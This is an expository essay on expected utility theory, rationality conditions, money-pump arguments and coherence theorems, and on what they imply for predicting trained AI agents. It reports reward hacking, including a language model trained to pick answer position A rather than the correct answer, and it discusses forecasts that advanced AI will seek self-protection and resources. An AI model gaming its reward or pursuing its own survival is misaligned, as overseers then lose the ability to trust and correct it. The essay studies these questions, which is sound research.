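# The weakest rationality conditions that still make bounded AI agents predictable

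## Preferences, expected utility and trained agents

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when the outcomes of its actions are uncertain. Economists and philosophers developed it with people in mind, but AI safety researchers also use it to predict what AI agents will do, including agents nobody has built yet. Their predictions depend on the theory's assumptions about choice, and a trained AI system may not meet all of them. So it matters how many of the assumptions a forecaster can drop and still make the same predictions.

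Suppose a company leaves an AI agent running overnight on a server to write a report. The agent can email a short report immediately or keep working. If it keeps working, there is a one-in-five chance that the server crashes and wipes everything, leaving no report. If the server survives, the agent can send either a full report or the short one. The company knows all of this, but it does not know the agent's preferences. Without some assumption about how the agent chooses, the company has no basis for predicting what it will find in the morning.

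### Lotteries, plans and decision trees

An outcome is a description of how things end up. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires it to cover everything the agent cares about. The overnight case has three outcomes: no report, a short report and a full report. This list assumes that the agent does not care when the short report goes out. If it did, an early short report and a late one would be different outcomes.

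A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a decision tree is a branching diagram of the whole situation. At some points in the tree the agent picks the branch, at others chance does, and every path ends in an outcome. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses such trees to study agents whose final goals nobody knows. A plan (Tarsney's word is "strategy") specifies what to do at every choice point, and each plan yields one lottery. An agent that sends the short report at once never reaches its later choice, so three plans are enough here:

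| Plan | No report | Short report | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send now | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry on, then send the full report | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Carry on, then send the short report | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The theory starts from preferences between lotteries. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B. The agent prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, if both hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many economists take a preference to be a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice.

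### The four conditions

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences between lotteries, now usually stated as four. In these conditions, A, B and C stand for any lotteries, including those that give one outcome for certain. The lottery pA + (1−p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can rank any two options, with ties allowed.
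- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a probability p for which B ~ pA + (1−p)C. Some gamble between the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing both options with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order.

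In the overnight case, the two plans that involve carrying on have the same 0.2 chance of a crash. Under independence, this shared risk does not affect which plan an agent prefers, so an agent that prefers a full report to a short one must also prefer "carry on, then send the full report" to "carry on, then send the short report".

Suppose an agent ranks a full report first, a short one second and no report last. Continuity requires that there be some crash risk at which the agent is indifferent between getting the short report for certain and trying for the full one, where a crash would leave no report. An agent that would never accept any chance of losing everything, however small, violates this condition. Many people say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a dropped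 $10 bill. The same article is more doubtful about completeness, and questions whether an agent ought to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Defenders of the conditions often appeal to money pumps, which are series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.

### What the representation theorem proves

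Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy the four conditions if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(A) = Σ p(o) · u(o).

The sum is over outcomes o, and p(o) is the probability of o under A. The expected utility EU(A) is therefore the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.

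The proof assigns the value 0 to the worst outcome, no report, and 1 to the best, a full report. By continuity, there is a gamble between those two that the agent likes exactly as much as the short report. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of the full report, the short report gets the value 3/4. By independence, replacing the short report with its matching gamble inside any lottery doesn't change where that lottery ranks. After these replacements, every lottery is a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Its expected utility is the chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery where that chance is higher.

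This agent's expected utility is 0.75 if it sends the short report now, 0.8 if it carries on and sends the full report, and 0.6 if it carries on but then sends the short one, so it carries on. An agent that ranked the three outcomes the same way but assigned the short report a utility of 0.9 would send it immediately.

The utilities are unique only up to a choice of scale and origin. Multiplying them all by 4 and adding 1 gives the three outcomes utilities of 1, 4 and 5. The three plans then score 4, 4.2 and 3.4, so their order is unchanged. Any other utility function that represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b with a above zero, much as Fahrenheit is a rescaling of Celsius. A utility of 0.9 therefore does not measure how intensely an agent wants something, and one agent's utilities are not directly comparable with another's.

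Completeness and transitivity alone guarantee only that the outcomes can be numbered in order of preference. Averages of those numbers don't show which risky option an agent prefers. For example, no report, a short report and a full report could be numbered 0, 1 and 2, or equally 0, 1 and 1.1. Suppose the agent can send the short report now or continue working, with an 80% chance of finishing the full report and a 20% chance of having none. Sending now is worth 1 under either numbering, but continuing averages 1.6 under the first and 0.88 under the second, so the better option depends on which numbering is used. Predicting choices under risk also requires continuity and independence, or other conditions in their place.

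The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that one can treat utilities as basic and derive preferences from them, or the reverse. If preferences are basic, u summarizes a pattern of preferences, which a system could fit by working out averages, by habit, or by looking up its answers in a very large table.

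The theorem also does not restrict what the agent wants. Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption, but one about means that is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. An agent that most wants the company to get no report can satisfy the four conditions as easily as a diligent one.

### Bounded agents and trained agents

A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computation, which the theorem does not account for. The overnight tree is small enough to draw by hand, but a task with thirty yes-or-no choices in a row has more than a billion paths. Faster hardware does not remove the difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can tractably compute choices that comply with the conditions. An agent with such a utility function must either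 approximate or keep to the conditions and give up on doing well by that function.

Training raises a separate problem, which would remain even with unlimited computation. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, stored in the parameters of a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores the agent's behaviour with a number, the reward, and adjusts the parameters so that actions which led to high reward become more likely in similar situations. This procedure does not guarantee that the reward is the agent's utility function. The essay *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* makes the modest claim, which is hard to dispute, that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximise the reward function.

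In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues trained a video game agent on levels where a coin always sat at the far end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent kept running to the end of the level. It could still play the game well, but reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. The experimenters rewarded the model for correct answers to multiple-choice questions whose right answer was at position A, and it learned to choose that position rather than find the right answer.

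*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states, as a general lemma, that an agent trained in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may competently pursue the wrong one elsewhere. The overnight agent could easily have been trained in such an environment. Suppose that in training its full reports were also its longest, and that users rated them highest. Agents seeking full reports, long reports or high ratings would all have earned the same reward. The company may have written the reward function and still not know the agent's utilities, if the agent has any.

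### Three kinds of prediction

To forecast a particular choice, such as whether this agent will carry on tonight, we need to know the agent's utilities, or at least narrow bounds on them. The ranking of outcomes is not enough, as the two agents that value the short report at 0.75 and 0.9 show. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes one way to learn an agent's utilities, which he calls predictability through design competence. If the designers succeed in giving an agent a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. This method is less reliable than it sounds, because the designers may have rewarded one thing and got an agent that pursues another.

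Other forecasts describe what agents tend to do when nobody knows their goals. Suppose someone draws the utilities of the three outcomes independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In a third of the draws, the agent likes the short report best and sends it now. In half of the draws, carrying on is better whatever the exact utilities. In the remaining sixth, the agent likes the full report best and no report least, and it carries on if the utility of the short report is less than 80% of the way from the worst to the best. About 63% of the agents therefore carry on. This figure can't be used to predict what any single agent will do, and it depends on how the utilities are drawn, which need not resemble how training produces agents.

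The best-known forecast about AI agents is of this type. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency. Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals, such as survival, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

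A forecast can also start from an agent's past choices. Suppose the company knows that its agent ranks the full report first and no report last, and has seen it carry on when the crash risk was 20% but send the short report when the risk was 30%. If the four conditions hold, the short report's utility lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose the agent must now choose between a 50% chance of a short report and a 30% chance of a full one, with no report otherwise. The first option is worth at least 0.35 and the second 0.3, so the agent should take the first. The company can predict this without knowing why the agent values reports, but only if the agent's preferences are the same in the new situation as in the old ones.

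In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used simple mazes to test whether the choices of trained agents support inferences like this. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one such goal and others had two in succession. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, a situation for which training had not determined the right choice, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. For each agent, they fitted one score per object so that the gap between two scores gave the probability of choosing one over the other. They then tested the scores on pairs left out of the fitting. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of those pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

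The agents' preferences also reflected their training in ways that could not be predicted from the latest reward. The agents usually gave more weight to shape than to colour, and those trained on a second goal still valued features of the first.

The 89.73% figure is lenient because it counts only the direction of a preference, so an agent that chose the cross in 51 of 100 runs counts the same as one that chose it in 99. The mazes also made the observers' work easier. Reaching the red cross is the same outcome in every maze, so Brown and Young could compare choices across situations without deciding what the agent took the outcomes to be. An observer has to decide this for an agent that writes reports or answers email, since a short report sent at midnight may or may not be the same outcome as one sent at dawn.

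## When a rationality condition rules anything out

A rationality condition helps a forecaster only if some possible behaviour would violate it. Whether such behaviour exists depends partly on which outcomes the observer treats as the same.

Condition A is weaker than condition B if every behaviour that satisfies B also satisfies A, but not the reverse. The predictive content of a condition is the set of behaviours it excludes. A weaker condition excludes less but covers more agents, and any forecast that follows from A also holds for every agent that satisfies B. A forecaster therefore wants the weakest condition that still implies the forecast.

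### Counting what a condition excludes

Suppose the company asks the overnight agent to pick one item from every possible menu of two or more items, and records its picks. If the items are no report, a short report and a full report, there are three menus of two items and one of three, so the agent can respond in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only 6 of these fit a strict ranking, because three items can be ranked in 6 ways and each ranking determines all four picks.

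In 12 of the other 18 patterns, the picks from pairs fit a ranking, but the agent doesn't pick its top item from the menu of three. For example, it might pick the short report over the full one when those are the only two options, but pick the full one when "no report" is also on the menu. In the remaining 6, the picks from pairs form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. Property alpha alone excludes all 18. It requires that whatever the agent picks from a menu, it also picks from any smaller menu that still contains that item. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) credits Amartya Sen with the proof that choices fit a strict ranking exactly when they satisfy property alpha.

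Four items form six pairs, four triples and one menu of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 possible patterns of choice. Only 24 of them, or about 0.12%, fit a ranking. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) reports that five items give more than 309 billion patterns, of which only 120 fit a ranking.

Economists have proposed many weaker conditions, often to allow for limited reasoning. One of them lets an agent make a shortlist by one criterion and choose from it by another. Suppose an agent choosing between drafts first discards any draft with at least five fewer sources than another on the menu, then picks the shortest of the rest. Draft A has 10 sources and 9 pages, B has 7 sources and 6 pages, and C has 4 sources and 3 pages. The agent picks A over C, C over B, and B over A. No ranking of the drafts fits these choices, but anyone who knows the rule can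 predict all of them.

Weak WARP, a weak version of the "weak axiom of revealed preference", is even more permissive. If the agent picks x when offered only x and y, and picks x again from a larger menu containing both, it never picks y from a menu that includes both and adds only options from the larger menu.

| Condition | Patterns allowed with four items | Share of 20,736 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 24 | 0.12% |
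| Shortlist with two criteria | 264 | 1.3% |
| Weak WARP | 7,296 | 35.2% |
| No circle among picks from pairs | 7,776 | 37.5% |

The shortlist and weak WARP figures follow from a companion paper by the same three researchers, *On the number of non-isomorphic choices on four elements* (2022). They sorted the patterns into 864 classes of 24, where patterns in the same class differ only in the names of the items. They found that 11 classes fit a shortlist and 304 satisfy weak WARP.

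A strict ranking is a special case of a shortlist, and every shortlist satisfies weak WARP, so these three conditions can be ordered from strongest to weakest. The ban on circles allows the most patterns, but it doesn't fit anywhere in that order, because allowing more patterns doesn't always make a condition weaker. The agent with the three drafts follows a shortlist but violates the ban. An agent with no circle among its pairs could still pick its least favourite item from the menu of four, which no shortlist permits.

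Transitivity also has weaker and stronger forms when an agent can treat several items as equally good. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) distinguishes three. Acyclicity, the weakest, requires only that strict preferences never form a cycle. Quasi-transitivity requires strict preference to be transitive, and full transitivity requires indifference to be transitive as well. An agent that prefers a 20% crash risk to a 22% one, but is indifferent between 20% and 21% and between 21% and 22%, is quasi-transitive but not fully transitive. A bounded agent could easily have such preferences because it cannot detect small differences.

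Even the permissive conditions exclude nearly all patterns of choice when there are many items. Giarlotta and colleagues prove that, for each of thirteen models of choice, the share of patterns it allows falls toward zero as the number of items grows. An agent that satisfies one of these models on a set of items also satisfies it on every subset. So if weak WARP allows 35% of patterns on a group of four items, it allows at most 0.35 × 0.35 on two groups that share at most one item. Sixteen items contain at least 20 groups of four in which no two groups share more than one item, so weak WARP allows at most 0.35²⁰ of the patterns on sixteen items, which is less than one in a billion.

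These shares can overstate what an observer could learn. Sixteen items make 65,519 menus of two or more, and nobody will see an agent choose from all of them. An observer who sees only the three pairs in the report example could record any of 8 patterns, and 6 of those fit a ranking. The shares also treat every pattern as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a trained agent.

Many trained agents also answer differently when asked the same question twice, so their behaviour has to be described with probabilities. One lenient condition is that the items can be scored so that the agent picks the higher-scored item of each pair at least half the time. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), this condition covers 0.75 of the space of possible probabilities for three items, the same fraction as 6 patterns out of 8. An agent with randomly drawn probabilities would therefore usually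 pass.

### How the content disappears

All of these counts depend on treating a short report picked from one menu as the same item as a short report picked from another. If the agent cares what else was on the menu, then "a short report when the alternative was a full one" and "a short report when all three were available" are different outcomes. The three items and four menus give nine such outcomes. None of them appears on more than one menu, so property alpha rules out nothing, and each of the 24 patterns fits some ranking.

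Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, takes this idea to its limit. Let an outcome be a complete history of the world, including every observation the agent makes and every action it takes. Now pick any policy at all. Give a history utility 1 if the agent's action at every step is the one that the policy specifies, and 0 otherwise. An agent following the policy is certain to get utility 1, and no plan can do better, so the policy maximises expected utility. (Shah's own version awards 1 at each step, which gives the same result if every run has the same length.)

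Suppose the overnight agent writes a page, deletes it, and repeats this until morning, then empties the folder. It looks broken, but it is still an expected utility maximiser, with a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of actions and 0 to everything else.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still true, but an observer can no longer learn much from it. Shah points out that in a world without chance, the conditions on lotteries don't apply, which leaves only transitivity. With chance, independence does exclude some preferences between lotteries over histories. But an agent lives through only one history, and each offer an observer makes becomes part of it, so the observer can never offer the same two complete histories twice to see whether the agent changes its mind.

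A reply on the same forum, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, sets out Shah's argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. According to the reply, the logic is sound, but Shah overlooks an important connection between maximising a utility function and being goal-directed.

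If Shah is right, Omohundro's forecast that AI agents will protect themselves and acquire resources cannot follow from expected utility maximisation alone. An agent that lets someone switch it off at midnight maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to histories where it does so and 0 to all others. But Shah rejects only the inference from intelligence to goal-directedness, and he treats how likely people are to build goal-directed agents as a separate question.

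### Putting the content back

One way to make a rationality condition rule out some behaviour is to fix the list of outcomes before watching the agent. This assumes that the agent doesn't care about anything the list leaves out. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller has paid twice for nothing if the outcomes are only the cities where they might end up, but not if the outcomes include having visited Paris. So when an agent appears to violate a condition, either its preferences are inconsistent or the list left out something it cares about, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

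Another way is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at some final time. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* does this for a world without chance. Suppose the company opens the report folder at 6 a.m. Just before then, the folder holds no report, a short one or a full one, and the agent can change it to any of the three. A rule for this last step assigns a final state to each of the three starting states, so there are 27 possible rules.

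An agent that follows the rule of leaving the folder as it is keeps an empty folder when it could have had a full report, and keeps a full report when it could have had an empty folder. Both choices are optimal only if the two states are equally good, and the same reasoning applies to the short report. So the rule is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between all three final states. The same is true of the 5 other rules under which no two starting states lead to the same final state. The remaining 21 rules are each optimal for some agent that prefers some final states to others.

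The theorem extends this to longer tasks by working backwards. An earlier state has the same value as the best final state the agent can reach from it. If the agent chooses state A over B on one occasion and B over A on another, the two must have equal value, and so must the final states they lead to.

According to the same post, any policy is optimal again if earlier steps can carry their own rewards, and the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state, as most real agents are. The extra assumption is that the agent cares only about a later state, not about anything that happens on the way to it. An agent can be fully rational and still not meet this assumption, for example if it cares whether it had to lie to finish the report.

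A third proposal keeps utilities over histories but requires the utility function to be simple. For an agent that twitches unpredictably, the 1-or-0 function would have to list the right twitch for every possible history, and for a long task no computer could store the list. This is a plausible reason to expect that we won't meet such agents, but it concerns which agents people can build, not rationality. Simple utility functions also don't always produce ambitious agents. Grace mentions an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". Its utility function can be written in one line, and it behaves much like the language model that learned to choose position A in its multiple-choice training.

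Grace objects to Shah on different grounds. She argues that the conditions can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, because they constrain the combination of an agent's behaviour and its internal preferences. She imagines an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then saves $1 by switching to evenings only for $6. An agent could want exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the assistant in fact prefers more gym access and more money, it has a reason to change, and Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average.

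This seems right, but it assumes several things about the agent. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists them: the agent has to detect the inconsistency, expect losses large enough to matter, want to avoid them, and be able to change its own preferences. The agent's makers could instead find and correct the inconsistency themselves. Grace says that the strength of the pressure toward coherence is unknown. She also assumes that the agent has internal preferences distinct from its behaviour, and an observer who sees only its purchases cannot check what those preferences are.

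### Telling goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish an agent's goals from its errors in pursuing them. The paper splits an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's competence, biases and errors. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

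Suppose the overnight agent always carries on at midnight and sends the full report if the server survives. There are at least three ways to explain this policy:

- The agent is a maximiser. Carrying on and sending the full report each have a reward of 1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the agent always takes the action with the highest reward.
- The agent minimises the opposite reward. Carrying on and sending the full report each have a reward of −1, every other action has a reward of 0, and the agent always takes the action with the lowest reward. It fails at its goal as thoroughly as possible.
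- The agent has a fixed habit. Every action has a reward of 0, and the agent would behave the same way whatever the rewards were.

The explanations predict the same action in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the host Daniel Filan raised the maximiser and minimiser case with Shah, who agreed that nobody can tell the two apart without additional assumptions.

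An observer who knew the whole policy could predict the agent's actions without choosing an explanation for them. The choice matters when someone modifies the agent. If an upgrade removes its planning errors, the maximiser will keep sending full reports and the minimiser will start to avoid them. If the reporting is a habit, the observer has no goal from which to predict what the upgraded agent will do.

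The first explanation is not much simpler than the second by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Any such program also yields the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. All three explanations come close to this minimum, because a few extra lines are enough to construct each of them from the policy. Turning any explanation into its opposite requires only two minus signs. These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short.

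Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than these three. Experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods. A full account of someone's goals and errors would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would then count against the sensible account.

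Requiring a simple utility function does not by itself rule out any policy, because the simplest function assigns zero to every outcome and fits any policy if the agent acts from habit. To get a useful answer, the observer must also assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make.

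Brown and Young's maze experiment relied on such an assumption. They fitted a score to each object, assuming that an agent tends to reach the object with the higher score. If we reverse the sign of every score and assume that the agent tends to reach the object with the lower score, we get the same predictions, which are right for the same 89.73% of pairs.

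## What avoiding exploitation does and does not require

Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to have consistent preferences because inconsistent ones would leave them worse off. The usual example is a money pump against an agent with cyclic preferences.

Take an agent that prefers draft B to draft A, C to B, and A to C, like the agent that first discarded drafts with too few sources and then picked the shortest. Give it draft A and a budget of $10. It would rather keep its money, but it will pay $1 for a draft it prefers. A trader now makes it three offers in a row:

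| Offer | Draft after accepting | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $10 |
| Swap A for B and pay $1 | B | $9 |
| Swap B for C and pay $1 | C | $8 |
| Swap C for A and pay $1 | A | $7 |

The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new draft. It ends up with its original draft and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the offers. In the first example of this, from 1955, which *Money-Pump Arguments* retells, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three swaps of job contracts. The professor ends up with the starting contract and has lost $60.

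### What the simple pump needs

The pump requires a trader who knows the agent's preferences and has the right drafts to offer. The agent must also be willing to pay for each swap, though the price can be tiny. If the agent cares only about whole dollars, the trader can ask for a small chance of a dollar instead.

The pump also works only on an agent that treats every offer as the last choice it will ever make. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this assumption. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can work backwards from the last one. If it held C, it would pay to swap C for A, so swapping B for C would leave it with A and $7. It would rather keep B and $9, so it makes the first swap and refuses the second, paying $1 in total for a draft it prefers to the one it had.

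Planning ahead helps only if the agent predicts its own later choices or sticks to its plan. Suppose it plans to make two swaps and stop at C. Once it has C, the only draft on offer is A, which it prefers to C, so it abandons the plan and pays a third time. If it had resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and stuck to that, it would still have draft A and $10.

A trader could probably exploit an agent by keeping later offers secret, but Gustafsson does not count that as evidence against the agent's preferences, because a better-informed trader can take advantage of a perfectly rational agent. His own money pumps work on agents that know the whole decision tree from the start.

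### A pump for agents that look ahead

In the version that *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent again starts with draft A and $10. The trader leaves as soon as the agent accepts an offer:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. If the agent refuses, swap A for C at no charge.
3. If it refuses again, swap A for B at no charge.

The agent prefers B to A, so it would accept the last offer. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with B, and since it prefers C to B, it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would then leave it with C. The agent prefers A to C even at a cost of $1, so it pays and ends up with A and $9. If it had refused all three offers, it would have had A and $10.

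An agent that considered each offer in isolation would do better here, because it would refuse to pay for a draft it already had, refuse to swap A for C, and then swap A for B at no charge. The simple pump works on agents that don't look ahead and the upfront pump works on agents that do, so the trader has to know how the agent reasons as well as what it prefers.

An earlier design, which repeated offers that the agent had refused, also worked on agents with foresight, but it required the agent to keep trusting its future rationality even after making an irrational choice. In the upfront pump, the choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the dealings immediately. Gustafsson therefore only has to assume that the agent is rational, and expects to remain so, at points it can reach without an irrational choice. The same construction works for a cycle of any length. If the agent's preferences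 stay the same when an option improves by a penny, a longer series of offers can make it pay more than $1 million at the first step.

To conclude that a preference cycle is irrational, Gustafsson also needs some principles about choices made in sequence:

- Decision-tree separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on options it has already passed up.
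- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Preferential invulnerability: if some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, however unlikely the situation.

The argument also requires a limit on how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes, so that "A, having paid for it needlessly" counts as the same outcome as A.

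An agent with cyclic preferences can also escape the upfront pump by sticking to a plan of refusing every offer. Gustafsson thinks this defence of cyclic preferences fails in every version. At the last offer the agent prefers B to A, so if it sticks to the plan it chooses against its own preference. If adopting the plan makes it prefer A, its preferences are no longer cyclic, and the argument against cycles has succeeded. If it instead wants to avoid exploitation for its own sake, it cares about an opportunity that has already gone, like someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive.

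These replies are reasonable as claims about rationality, but they are much less useful for forecasting an agent's behavior. An engineer could train an agent to keep to its plans whether or not philosophers consider that rational. Gustafsson does not claim that anyone is likely to encounter a money pump, or that acyclic preferences are useful.

### Beyond cycles

A ban on cycles is much weaker than the four conditions of expected utility theory. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump argument does not even establish transitivity, because it rules out only cycles of strict preference. An agent that prefers a 20% crash risk to a 22% one, but is indifferent between 21% and either of them, violates transitivity without having such a cycle.

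One of Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity closes this gap by assuming that any worsening, however slight, breaks a tie. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a 22% risk and a 21% risk, and between 21% and 20%, but would pay more than two cents to have 20% instead of 22%. Now charge one cent for the 21% option and two cents for the 20% option. The agent prefers 22% for free to 21% for one cent, and 21% for one cent to 20% for two cents, because it was indifferent between the risks in each pair and the first option is cheaper. But it still prefers 20% for two cents to 22% for free, so it now has a strict cycle, and the upfront pump works on it.

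Gustafsson builds pumps for three of the four conditions. Most of his arguments rely on conditions he has already defended:

| Condition | Type of argument | Other conditions it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| No strict cycles | Money pump | None |
| Completeness | Money pump | None |
| Transitivity | Money pump | Completeness |
| Independence | Money pump | Completeness, transitivity |
| Continuity | Almost a money pump | Completeness, transitivity, independence |

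If the argument for completeness fails, the arguments for the conditions below it in the table lose a premise. Critics have focused on that argument because an agent with preferential gaps may be able to avoid a money pump by remembering what it has turned down. Independence can also be disputed, because agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes have their own ways of handling sequences of choices.

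An agent can violate continuity without being exploited in the ordinary sense. For example, an overnight agent might compare plans first by their chance of producing no report, and consider anything else only if those chances are equal. It would pay $1 to remove a crash risk of one in a thousand, and the same $1 to remove a risk of one in a billion. That may be foolish, but the agent gets a lower risk of crashing each time it pays. To defend continuity, Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, which forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. He accepts that this principle may be less compelling than the ban on ordinary exploitation.

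An agent could compare lotteries by the chance of the worst outcome, breaking ties by the chance of the next worst, and so on. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, its preferences are complete, transitive and independent, and no money pump can force it into a sure loss. Yet it does not maximise expected utility, so immunity to money pumps does not guarantee expected utility maximisation, even in an agent that can rank every pair of options.

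### The dispute over coherence theorems

Omohundro went further in *The Basic AI Drives*, writing that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources without benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, cited a family of "coherence theorems" to argue that an agent must be harming its own interests somewhere if nobody can view its behaviour as expected utility maximisation. Both inferred that sufficiently capable agents will look like expected utility maximisers.

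Omohundro and Yudkowsky need a theorem showing that every agent either can be represented as an expected utility maximiser or is liable to follow a dominated plan. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. He calls a plan dominated if another available plan would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. A plan can be strictly dispreferred without being dominated. In the free choice between drafts A, B and C, the agent with cyclic preferences likes every draft less than some other, so any choice is strictly dispreferred, but a plan is dominated only if the agent pays needlessly.

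Thornley reviews the theorems people usually cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention losses or plans, and neither does Leonard Savage's, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

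The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid domination. Under the theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley argues that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness and continuity.

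Money-pump arguments have premises that may be false of AI systems. Thornley notes that a forecaster needs decision-tree separability as a factual claim about advanced agents, rather than as a principle of rationality. The claim is that their choices do not depend on options they have already passed up. An agent that remembers what it refused and acts on that memory is a counterexample.

*There are no coherence theorems* attracted a long discussion, including some good objections. One commenter proved a theorem of roughly the right kind. Suppose that for any two states of the world, there is an amount the agent would pay to move from one to the other, where a negative amount means the agent would have to be paid. Suppose also that no series of moves that returns to its starting state makes the agent pay out on balance. If the agent would pay $2 to move from A to B and $1 to move from B to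 C, it must then demand at least $3 to move from C back to A. Otherwise someone could profit by taking the agent around the loop.

Thornley accepted that this is a theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also implicitly assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move.

Other critics thought the title *There are no coherence theorems* misleading, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem obviously has something to do with coherence, and people who summarise a theorem in English often leave out assumptions. One commenter compared the post to an essay denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that their assumptions don't hold for every voting system. The commenter also doubted that the writers Thornley quotes believed the strong claim. Grace, for instance, had added that the situations in which an inconsistent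 agent loses out may never arise.

Thornley answered that he also denied the weaker claim that every agent not representable as an expected utility maximiser follows a dominated plan in at least one situation. The follow-up post *Let's look for coherence theorems* states a version of the claim precisely and reports a proof that it is false in general. However, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* credits Stuart Armstrong with showing that immunity to a generalised money pump is equivalent to the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions without continuity. This result is strong, but without continuity the conditions do not guarantee that an agent is an expected utility maximiser.

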